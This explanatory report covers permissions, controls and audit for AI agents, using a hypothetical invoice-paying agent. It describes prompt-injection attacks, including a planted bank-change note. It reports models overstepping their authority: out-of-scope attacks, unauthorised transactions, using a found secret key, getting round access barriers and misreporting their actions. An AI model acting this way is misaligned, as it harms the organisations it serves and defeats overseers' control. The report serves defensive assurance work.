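# Assuring AI agents before deployment: control design, permissions and audit

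## What are an AI agent's permissions and controls, and what does it mean to assure them?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call to read from or change another system, such as a customer database or a payment system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six security agencies from five countries, contrasts agents with generative AI, which makes text or images for people to use. An agent can edit a record, send a message or move money itself. There is still no consensus definition of the term, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations deploying agents.

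An organisation that gives software this much reach needs assurance, which means justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that the system meets stated requirements. If a system only answers questions, evidence about its answers provides much of this assurance, but if it also acts, people need to know what it can do and what would stop it.

A hypothetical agent in a company's accounts department reads supplier invoices from email, matches them to purchase orders (the company's own records of what it ordered) and prepares about 10,000 payments a month. The agent is allowed to release payments of up to $500, and an accountant approves larger ones. It is not allowed to change suppliers' bank details.

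Much of this is ordinary work for an agent today. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reports what companies said around the middle of that year. Some were developing agents for narrow, high-volume jobs such as turning submitted documents into structured data. The invoice agent does that and then pays the invoice.

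### How an agent works

The model in such a system is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The company's staff write its instructions in plain language, covering what the job is, what to do with a damaged attachment and when to ask for help. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions, such as the fact that one supplier always bills in two parts. The tools here are the mailbox, the purchase-order database and the payment system. Ordinary software, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, surrounds all of this. It turns the model's output into actions and their results into new input for the model.

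They describe the result as a loop of planning, acting and observing, and they do not count a system without that loop as an agent. One invoice might go through it like this:

1. The harness gives the model its instructions, the text of a new email and a list of the tools it can call.
2. The model outputs a request to look up purchase order 4471.
3. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input.
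4. The model outputs a request to pay the supplier $312.
5. The payment system releases the money, because the sum is under $500. A request for $3,120 would wait for the accountant.
6. The harness reports the outcome to the model, which outputs a closing note or a next step.

Words such as "plan" and "choose" are shorthand in this field. Reid and colleagues use them to mean only that the output looks like what a person would produce if they were planning, and they make no claim about understanding.

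The model outputs a proposed action as text, and other software executes it, so the model never accesses the bank account directly. The company can place a check between the proposal and the execution, and most of what people call controls on agents operates at that point or depends on it.

Without such a check, the agent acts on the model's wrong answers. Suppose a standing order sets no price, and the model misreads a $48 invoice as $480. A chatbot would display the wrong figure, and the person reading it might notice. The agent instead puts the figure in the amount field of a payment request. The payment system pays it because the request is properly formed and for less than $500, so the error goes through even though every component except the model has worked correctly.

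According to IMDA, a model can misuse tools by calling one that does not exist, calling the wrong one, or calling the right one with the wrong input. A call to a non-existent tool will normally fail immediately. Calling the right tool with the wrong input is a bigger problem, because the receiving system will normally process the request like any other. Errors can also affect later steps. In IMDA's example, a supply chain agent makes up a stock figure, which causes later steps to order far too much or too little. Some actions are also hard to undo. An agent can move a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it can't take back an email sent to an outsider.

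IMDA also separates erroneous actions from unauthorised ones. The invoice agent's $480 payment is an error, but the agent had the authority to make it. A change to a supplier's bank details would be unauthorised even if the new details were correct. The company can prevent any such change by withholding access. Withholding access can't separate right payments from wrong ones under $500, so the limit only caps how much each mistake costs.

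An attacker can also make the model fail through prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An agent that reads invoices from email is exposed in the same way, since anyone who knows the address can send it text. An attacker might add a note below a plausible invoice saying that the supplier has changed banks and the agent should update the account number before paying.

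How much the attacker gains depends on what the agent can do. The agencies describe a similar scenario, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and so inherits the agent's access. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The scenario is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, but it shows why the agencies tie the level of risk directly to an agent's privileges.

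### What the agent can do, and how far it decides for itself

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, two properties that people often fail to separate when they call an agent "powerful". Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

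An agent's autonomy and its action-space can vary independently. IMDA illustrates this with agents that help software engineers. Two such agents might both work without human approval. One can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but it cannot write to files or reach outside systems. The other can browse the web, write code and deploy it to users. They have about the same autonomy but very different action-spaces. A bad diagnosis wastes an engineer's time, while a bad deployment reaches customers. If two agents can both browse the web and modify files, but a person must approve each step of only one of them, they have the same action-space but different autonomy.

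An agent's action-space grows as it gains access to more systems. An agent confined to a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) can affect no other system. Access to internal databases widens its reach, and access to outside services widens it further. At each stage, write access matters more than read access. Agents that operate a whole computer and browser are an extreme case, because they can do whatever a person at the keyboard could do, even when the task is small.

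IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from least to most agent autonomy. At the first, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent and the person work together, and the person approves significant steps. At the third, the agent works alone except at failures or critical steps, such as a payment above a preset amount. At the fourth, a person only observes, perhaps by auditing the actions afterwards. The invoice agent as a whole belongs at the third level, although for payments under $500 it is effectively at the fourth.

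The distinction matters because the two properties affect different parts of a risk estimate. IMDA lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that decide how severe a failure would be, and autonomy among those that decide how likely one is. Removing the invoice agent's access to bank details reduces the harm a failure could do, while making it follow a fixed procedure probably makes failures less likely.

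In practice the distinction is less clear. The $500 limit seems to concern autonomy, since it determines when a person steps in. But if the payment system refuses larger payments without an accountant's approval, the limit also restricts what the agent can do on its own.

### Permissions and controls

A permission is a system-enforced right to perform a given operation on a given resource, such as reading the purchase-order table or creating a payment of up to $500. Suppose a company says its agent may not change suppliers' bank details. If the company has only put that rule in the agent's instructions, and the agent's login still has full editing rights over supplier records, the agent has the permission and the rule holds only as long as the model follows it. The agent lacks the permission only if the database administrators have withheld the editing right, so that the request fails whatever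 the model outputs.

Decisions about how much access to give an agent usually start from least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it.

A control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted action. Withholding a permission is one example. IMDA names three types as most relevant to agents: access controls, which limit what the agent can see, use or change; guardrails, which monitor and constrain its behaviour before, during or after it acts; and human approvals. Some of these controls are deterministic, meaning ordinary code gives the same answer to the same request, while others are model-dependent, meaning they work only if an AI model behaves as intended.

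Accountants distinguish between preventive and detective controls, and this distinction also works well for AI agents. A preventive control stops an unwanted event before it occurs, while a detective control finds it afterwards so that someone can correct it. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), its rulebook for federal managers, gives priority to preventive controls.

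For example, accounting software that rejects any invoice number it has already processed is a preventive control against paying the same invoice twice. A month-end reconciliation, in which a clerk compares the company's payment records with the bank statement and finds two payments for one delivery, is a detective control. GAO lists both techniques and adds that many activities can serve either purpose, depending on when and how an organisation uses them. Timing matters a lot for an agent that pays thousands of bills, because the money may be hard to recover by the end of the month.

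The other distinction is between design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control, working as specified, would prevent or detect the failure it is meant for. Its operation is effective if it works as specified in practice, over a period. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on internal control, requires auditors of American listed companies to test both.

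Suppose the accounting software compares invoice numbers character by character. A supplier resends invoice 1047 as "1047-A", the software treats it as new, and the company pays twice. The check ran exactly as specified, so the design was at fault. Now suppose the check also compares the supplier, date and amount, which would have caught the copy, but an administrator switched it off during an upgrade in March and forgot to switch it back on. In this case the design was sound, but the check did not operate. The first failure calls for a better rule, and the second for more frequent tests that the check is switched on.

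No set of controls removes every risk, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. IMDA leaves each organisation to judge whether it can tolerate that risk. For the invoice agent, residual risk includes every wrong payment of $500 or less. If all 10,000 payments in a month were for exactly $500, $5 million would leave the company without an accountant seeing any of it first. The real figure would be much lower, but the limit alone does not guarantee that. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors are stricter than IMDA and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that releases payments probably would not qualify.

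### Assurance and audit

Reid and colleagues describe assurance activities as checks on whether the controls work as intended. They treat the reliability of the agents themselves as a separate matter. Their examples of assurance activities include evaluation, red-teaming (in which testers deliberately attack the system), conformance testing and audit. In an audit, someone independent of the work compares evidence with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Independence matters because, as GAO puts it, reviewers are more objective when they have no responsibility for the activity under review.

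The PCAOB accepts that effective internal control cannot give absolute assurance, and that a control can count as effective despite an occasional deviation. Its standard concerns financial reporting rather than AI, so applying it to agents is an analogy. The analogy is close for the invoice agent, because such controls already cover the same work when clerks do it.

The company therefore needs to decide whether its assurance before deployment should cover how often the model reads an invoice correctly, what the agent can do when it misreads one, or both. It also needs to decide how someone who did not build the agent can check it.

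Controls are harder to check before launch because there is no period of real use to look back on. The PCAOB says that testing a control over a longer period gives more evidence, but before launch an auditor can examine only the control's design and learn about its operation only from trials. Under the PCAOB's standard, asking the engineers is not sufficient evidence on its own. The standard also requires auditors to test a control directly and does not let them infer that it works from the absence of errors. If the invoice agent runs for a month in trial and no supplier's bank details change, the block on changing them may be working, or nothing in that month's email may have led the agent to try.

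## Why is an accuracy score not enough to approve an agent?

Task accuracy is the share of test tasks on which an agent reaches the right result. Testers write tasks with known answers, run the agent on each one and count the successes. If the invoice agent handles 990 of 1,000 sample invoices correctly, its accuracy is 99%.

The company needs an accuracy score, because an agent that misreads a third of its invoices is useless even if every mistake is small. But the score leaves out much about how the agent fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that agent tests typically report one accuracy figure from one run in a fixed environment. An agent that fails on the same ten invoices every time gets the same score as one that fails on a different ten each time. A formatting slip and a deleted file each count as one failure.

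An accuracy score can also mislead because the test itself contains errors. Rabanser and colleagues ran some of their tests on τ-bench, in which agents handle simulated customers' requests for refunds and booking changes. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found in 2025 that the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answers in the key. The same agents scored significantly higher on the 26 tasks than on the full set.

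### Errors over many steps

An agent's accuracy on single steps can look much better than its record on whole tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, one wrong step spoils the task, and a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through 50 steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

So about 61% of tasks come out right. The $312 invoice described earlier needs only three outputs from the model, so about 97% of such invoices would come out right. Sorting out a disputed account might take 50 lookups, comparisons and messages. For 99% of those longer tasks to succeed, the model could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

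An agent with a 1% error rate at each of 50 steps would complete about 61% of its tasks without a mistake if its mistakes were independent. If no two mistakes ever fell in the same task, only half of its tasks would succeed. If one task in a hundred went wrong at every step and the rest had no mistakes, 99% would succeed. Agents can also notice and fix some of their own mistakes. Fixing half of them would cut the effective error rate to 0.5% per step and, if mistakes were independent, raise the success rate to about 78%. Testers can't tell which of these cases applies from the per-step error rate alone, so they have to run whole tasks.

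An agent that can carry out the early steps of a long task may still fail to deliver a result. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research projects, reports that its agent completed 26.5% of sub-tasks on average, and that only 1 of 15 full runs improved on the existing method the agent had been given. The agent could often start the work, for example by setting up a training run, but it struggled to finish. Research is much harder than paying invoices, and the test doesn't separate accumulated error from plain difficulty, so it can't confirm the 61% calculation.

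### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore run each task several times and report several measures. Average success is the share of all attempts that succeed. A stricter measure, usually written pass^k, is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all k attempts. A looser one, pass@k, is the share of tasks on which it succeeds at least once in k attempts.

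Two agents can both average 80% accuracy but differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose the first always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every task. If each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 80% of tasks, and the second does so on about 33% (0.8⁵). The company can learn which 20 tasks the first agent fails and give them to a person. It can't do that with the second agent, because any task might be the next to fail.

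Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a score they call outcome consistency. They calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate over repeated runs, and average the results across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent scores 1, and the erratic one scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

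They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of the 26 τ-bench tasks and on each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Where a model's settings allowed it, they also turned off the deliberate randomness in its output, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load.

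All the models had low outcome consistency. Accuracy rose over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

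The agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. If the invoice agent sometimes requests a payment before it looks up the purchase order, the right supplier may still receive the right amount, and a test that checks only the outcome will record a success.

The researchers then made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data that tools returned, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models handled the failures and format changes well, but many did noticeably worse after the rewording. An accuracy score measured with one version of the company's instructions may therefore not apply to an edited version.

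Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and only one harness for each. The newest models in their study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, has more recent results. On 48 tasks that it labels "go", GLM-5.3-Flash got 26 (54.2%) right at least once in three attempts but only 15 (31.2%) right every time, so the result depended on the attempt for 11 tasks. It failed the other 22 every time.

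An agent can be perfectly consistent and still be of no use, as GLM-5.3-Flash was when it failed every time on 18 tasks labelled "divert". GPT-6 Astra was also consistent on each "stop" task, getting either all three attempts right or none. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) handles this by sorting tasks into those an agent always, sometimes and never solves. That list is more useful than an average for a company deciding what to delegate.

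### What a clean test proves

Suppose the company tests the invoice agent and sees no failures at all. How much this proves depends on the number of runs.

Let p be the unknown share of tasks on which the agent fails, and suppose testers run n tasks drawn at random from the work it will do. The chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, testers rule out any value of p that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is the one for which

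(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent is tested on n cases and has no failures, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no failures.

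Testers need at least 59 runs without a failure to say with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048, just under 0.05. If one run fails, they need 93 runs in total. To say that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

For the invoice agent, 59 clean runs are weak evidence of reliability. They can't rule out a failure rate just under 5%, which would mean almost 500 wrong payments in a month of 10,000. Even a full month's trial without an error would be consistent with about three wrong payments in each later month.

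Serious failures can be too rare for a small test to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, describes replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's own staff with GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment. Another AI model, used as a monitor, flagged 34 of the results, or about one in 1,600, as serious misbehaviour, a category that includes deleting stored data without asking. Some of those flags may be wrong, but if the rate is right, a test of 59 such tasks would find no serious misbehaviour about 96% of the time.

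The bound also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the real work. Suppose the company tests the agent on 30,000 typed invoices without an error, but 2% of the invoices it later receives are handwritten and the agent misreads all of them. The test supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but the real rate is 200 in 10,000. Testing more typed invoices would lower the bound without making it more accurate. Testing the same 59 invoices repeatedly has a similar flaw, because it provides evidence only about those 59.

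An agent's environment can also change after the test. Databases can move, data formats can change and tools can be updated, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also warn that some models may behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

An accuracy score from ordinary inputs, such as routine invoices, doesn't measure how well an agent resists attack, because attackers look for inputs that make it fail and can try again when one doesn't work. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, allowed up to 15 prompt injection attempts per scenario against GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one attempt would succeed, compared with 27.0% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

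### What an error can cost

An accuracy score measures how often an agent is wrong, but not how much each mistake can cost. Suppose a company is choosing between two agents, each making 10,000 payments. Agent A makes a mistake in 0.1% of payments and may release up to $200,000 at a time. Agent B makes a mistake in 1% and may release up to $500. Agent A would make about 10 mistakes, which could cost up to $2 million in total, while Agent B would make about 100, which could cost up to $50,000.

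| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected errors in 10,000 payments | 10 | 100 |
| Most that one error can release | $200,000 | $500 |
| Most that the expected errors can release | $2,000,000 | $50,000 |

Agent A makes one-tenth as many mistakes as agent B, but together they could cost 40 times as much. The potential losses would be equal if agent B got 40% of its payments wrong, or if agent A's error rate fell to 1 in 40,000. By the rule of three, the company would need about 120,000 error-free runs to show that agent A had reached that rate. It can confirm agent B's $500 limit by reading the payment system's settings and trying to release $501.

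The limit also holds if the estimated error rate is wrong. If an update made the agents get every payment wrong, agent A could release $2 billion and agent B $5 million. Either amount would be disastrous for a small company, which might want to limit the monthly total as well as each payment. But the company would know the maximum in advance without knowing anything about the model.

The comparison assumes that each mistake is a single payment of the maximum amount and that the company recovers none of it. It also assumes that the payment system enforces the limits and that the agent has no other way to send money. It uses the expected number of errors, but an unlucky month would have more. Agent B can do the whole job only if every invoice is for $500 or less. If 2,000 of the 10,000 were larger, an accountant would have to approve those, which would take time and introduce human error.

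Accuracy would matter more if the invoices were all small. If a typical mistake cost $300 with either agent, agent A's ten errors would cost $3,000 and agent B's hundred would cost $30,000, so agent A would be the better choice on average despite its higher limit. The more accurate agent would also be the better choice if both had the same limit, or if most of the cost of a mistake were the staff time spent correcting it. The company has to decide whether it cares more about its losses in a typical month or in the worst one. A firm that could absorb a $30,000 loss every month but would not survive losing $2 million should choose agent B.

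Rabanser and colleagues also argue that an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They calculate safety from the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the expected severity when it does.

### Capability and staying within authority

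An agent can complete a task by doing something it had no authority to do. Suppose the invoice agent found a manager's password in an old email and used it to approve a large payment that was due. The right supplier would receive the right amount, and a test that checked only the result would count this as a success. Testers therefore need a separate measure of whether the agent stayed within its authority. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which proposes a format for reporting agent tests, recommends recording an agent's task success alongside the prohibited actions it attempts and those that controls block.

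On September 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results from simulated security tests. It counted the runs in which models completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and the simulation touched no real systems.

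The figures are not estimates of how often the model would overstep in ordinary use. AISI's main reservation was that the model might have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently as a result. Unlike the older models, which never asked for permission, GPT-6 Astra also often asked before acting. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval.

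An earlier AISI trial, which OpenAI describes in the system card, shows how much the wording of the scope can matter. When the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, GPT-6 Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. At that rate, it would still go out of scope in about 40 of 10,000 runs.

AISI measured capability separately by testing whether models could break into a simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Both capability and the rate of out-of-scope attacks rose from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

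A more capable model can also overstep less. OpenAI tested the same two models in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. When OpenAI added instructions about when to stop and ask the user, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates in normal use are probably lower. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the newer model is less likely overall to violate restrictions.

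Both sets of results can be right. AISI's model was working on difficult security tasks after earlier attempts had failed, while OpenAI's was doing office work that always had a safe route to completion. A company can't infer whether an agent will stay within its authority from its capability, or safely infer it from a test in a different setting. In one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked a planted target that was out of bounds, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't establish that the model would respect every limit on its authority in real use.

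Soon afterwards, in late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly because the model overstepped limits set by users. Internal tests had found that it was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within those limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It could continue a task without asking permission and use outside tools or services even when that might be unsafe. It was also less reliable in reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

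Neither report gives failure rates, so it isn't clear how far short the model fell. Jain also described a difficulty that applies to agents in general. OpenAI wants its models to push through obstacles instead of giving up early, but it is hard to encourage this while keeping them within scope. A task score rewards persistence and has no penalty for overstepping. The invoice agent fails the task if it stops at an "access denied" message, but may pass if it finds another way in. In OpenAI's tests of this situation, which mostly involved low stakes, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%.

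### The argument for control design first

The argument for putting control design ahead of accuracy has three premises:

1. Nobody can rule out errors by the model.
2. The harm that an error does depends on what the agent has the authority to do.
3. An organisation can limit that authority, and check the limits, before deployment.

If these are true, the company should first decide how large a loss it can accept and restrict the agent so that a mistake can't cause a larger one. It can then use accuracy tests to check whether the restricted agent does the job well enough to be worth using.

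The claim that errors can't be ruled out is well supported for agents with long or varied tasks. These agents' results vary between runs, and few organisations can afford the tens of thousands of realistic trials needed to show that a failure is very rare. The claim is weaker for a narrow job. If an agent only copies totals from one standard form, a company can cheaply run 30,000 old forms through it and compare the output with its records. This can provide good evidence of accuracy, as long as the form doesn't change.

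The link between harm and authority is clearest for payments, where a limit translates directly into dollars, but it also exists in jobs where the harm is harder to quantify. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an update agent that has write access to almost every file on a company's computers. Someone without administrator rights asks it to install a security patch and clear the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. An agent that could write only to the folders it needed for patches would have left the logs intact. An error also does more harm if the agent repeats it 10,000 times or if nobody can undo it.

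Limits can be checked in advance most reliably when deterministic controls enforce them, as with the payment system's $500 limit. As long as nobody changes the settings, a few well-chosen tests and a look at the configuration can establish that limit, but a few tests of the model establish very little. This is why IMDA advises organisations to restrict an agent's access to tools and outside systems at the planning stage.

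Finding all the limits that matter is difficult. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. The model found a secret key in the service's settings and used it to read messages, although nothing in the conversation permitted this. Anyone who had checked only the access the user meant to give would have missed this route. A company can rely on this premise only if it examines everything the agent can reach.

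There is also less evidence about agents with more authority. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It reports fairly strong evidence about agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence about agents that change configurations or act without a person in the loop. Organisations therefore know least about the agents that could do the most damage, which supports caution about errors. This gap in the evidence also weakens the case for relying on controls because, as Bilal and colleagues point out, a tool for checking network changes may work well in general but not have been shown to work with an AI agent.

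They propose defining each level of autonomy by the tools an agent may use to read, the tools it may use to write, and the checks it cannot bypass. For the invoice agent, the read tools would be the mailbox and the purchase-order database, the write tool would be the payment system, and the check would be the $500 limit. If the company later wanted the agent to edit supplier records, it would have to add a write tool and specify the new check that came with it. A change in authority would then be a visible decision that someone could review, even if the model and its accuracy score stayed the same.

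### Harm that permissions allow

The strongest objection to the argument is that permissions don't prevent harmful acts that they allow. If an insurer uses an agent to approve or refuse claims, no access rule can separate the wrong decisions from the right ones, as with payments under $500. A spending limit doesn't prevent wrong refusals either, because a refusal costs the insurer nothing.

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 claims, of which 8,000 are valid, and wrongly refuses 1% of the valid ones. That leaves 80 people without money they are owed. This could happen even if every control worked as designed and the agent never exceeded its authority. If the agent keeps its power to refuse claims, the number can only be reduced by making its decisions more accurate.

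The insurer could let the agent approve claims but require a person to make every refusal. This would be an improvement, but staff would have to review the 80 valid claims along with the invalid ones the agent catches, or about 2,080 cases if it catches them all. It would also help only if the reviewers disagree with the agent when it is wrong. And the agent could still approve invalid claims.

Errors of this kind seem to be common. Rabanser and colleagues checked the τ-bench runs for four types of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong transaction amounts, failure to verify a customer's identity, and giving in to customers who tried to get round the rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common type across all the models. An agent that issues the wrong refund usually has permission to issue refunds, so restricting its access would have prevented the mistake only if the company had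 stopped it from giving refunds at all. The sample was only 26 tasks and an AI model did the judging, so the result is weak evidence of how common such errors are elsewhere. The newest models broke the rules much less often, which suggests that better models reduce this kind of harm.

The insurer therefore needs accuracy evidence, but an overall score is not enough. Suppose 400 of the 8,000 valid claims come with documents in a second language, and 60 of the 80 wrongful refusals are among these 400. The agent then wrongly refuses 1% of valid claims overall, but 15% of those with second-language documents. The insurer would see this only if it measured accuracy for each group separately.

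The insurer might also hope that the agent would identify its own doubtful cases and pass them to a person. For that, the agent's confidence must generally be higher on the claims it gets right than on those it gets wrong. If an agent is 90% confident about every claim and correct 90% of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but can't be used to find the 10% that are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become noticeably better at matching their average confidence to their average accuracy. The models' ability to tell their own successes from their failures had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it had become worse for some of the most recent models. The insurer would have to test this ability on its own claims before letting the agent decide which cases a person should see.

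*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* advises testers to set minimum acceptable results before testing and not to combine the measures into one score. The insurer could require, for instance, that the agent wrongly refuse fewer than 1% of valid claims in every group. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300 valid claims from each group with no wrongful refusals.

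## How should an agent's permissions be set before deployment?

Under least privilege, an organisation starts the agent with no access and grants only the access its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, applied the rule to every program as well as every user.

Giving an agent a copy of an employee's login usually gives it access to far more than one job requires, though it is quicker to set up. An accounts clerk may be able to read old contracts, the staff directory and a shared drive full of passwords. The company tolerates this because the clerk ignores most of it, but an agent looking for a way to finish a task may not ignore it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give two examples of access that organisations often set too broadly: a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings, and an email assistant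 that can write to any inbox.

### From a task to a list of permissions

To apply least privilege to an agent, a company can follow five steps:

1. List the operations that the task requires.
2. Sort them into reading, proposing and committing.
3. Limit each one by resource, amount, time and number.
4. Give the agent its own identity and a named owner.
5. Record who delegated the authority to it.

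The list should specify operations, not just tools. "Access to the payment system" could mean drafting a payment, releasing it, cancelling it or changing who receives it, and the invoice agent needs only some of these. Even a tool that looks harmless may be unnecessary. IMDA suggests that a coding assistant with up-to-date software documentation may not need a broad web search tool.

Committing means making a change that takes effect, such as releasing money or overwriting a record. Proposing means preparing a change for someone else to commit, which is enough for many jobs. IMDA describes a system at Bank of Singapore, a private bank, that reads customers' tax submissions and property documents and drafts a memo on where their wealth came from. Its agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and staff make the final decision. Reading is usually safer than proposing or committing,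 but an agent that can read confidential data and send messages can still leak that data.

A limit on the size of each payment is rarely enough by itself. The invoice agent could pay a $3,000 invoice as six payments of $500, and the payment system would accept each one. The company also needs limits on the total the agent can pay against one invoice, to one supplier and in one day.

The company can use past payments to set these limits. The agent makes 10,000 payments a month, or about 455 on each of 22 working days. If they average $150, it releases about $68,000 a day. The company could allow 600 payments and $100,000 a day, which leaves some room for busy periods. Without the daily total, 600 payments of $500 could release $300,000 in a day. The daily total also caps the amount released in a month at $2.2 million, compared with $5 million under the $500 limit alone. However, genuine payments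 will stop on an unusually busy day until someone raises the limit.

The company might end up with these permissions:

| Operation | Permitted? | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice emails | Yes | Accounts mailbox, last 90 days | Invoices arrive there, and older mail may contain passwords |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | Open orders only | The agent has to match invoices to orders |
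| Draft a payment | Yes | One per invoice | A draft moves no money |
| Release a payment of up to $500 | Yes | $2,000 per supplier per week; 600 payments and $100,000 per day | These limits cap the loss from repeated errors and split payments |
| Release a payment above $500 | No | An accountant releases it | One error could cost too much |
| Choose the account that receives a payment | No | The payment system looks it up from the supplier's record | An account number in an email could be false |
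| Add a supplier or change bank details | No | The agent may pass requests to staff | It could otherwise create a destination and pay into it |
| Send email outside the company | No | The agent may draft replies for staff | Nobody can take back a sent email |
| Edit logs or its own permissions | No | None | The agent could hide its actions or remove its limits |

The company then has to compare the table with the agent's effective permissions, meaning everything the agent can do, including through inherited rights or other tools and agents. If the accounts mailbox also receives password-reset links for the payment system, an agent that can read the mailbox may be able to log in as an accountant. The table would then be wrong even though every entry matched the settings. The systems that carry out the operations also have to enforce the limits; stating them in the agent's instructions is not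 enough.

### Why one agent should not edit bank details and release payments

An employee who can both change a supplier's bank details and release payments can steal from the company alone, by entering his own account number and paying a genuine invoice. Segregation of duties prevents this by dividing such operations between people. The practice is central to David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. In their purchasing example, different people order the goods, record their arrival, record the invoice and authorise the payment, so employees would have to conspire to make the company pay for goods that never came.

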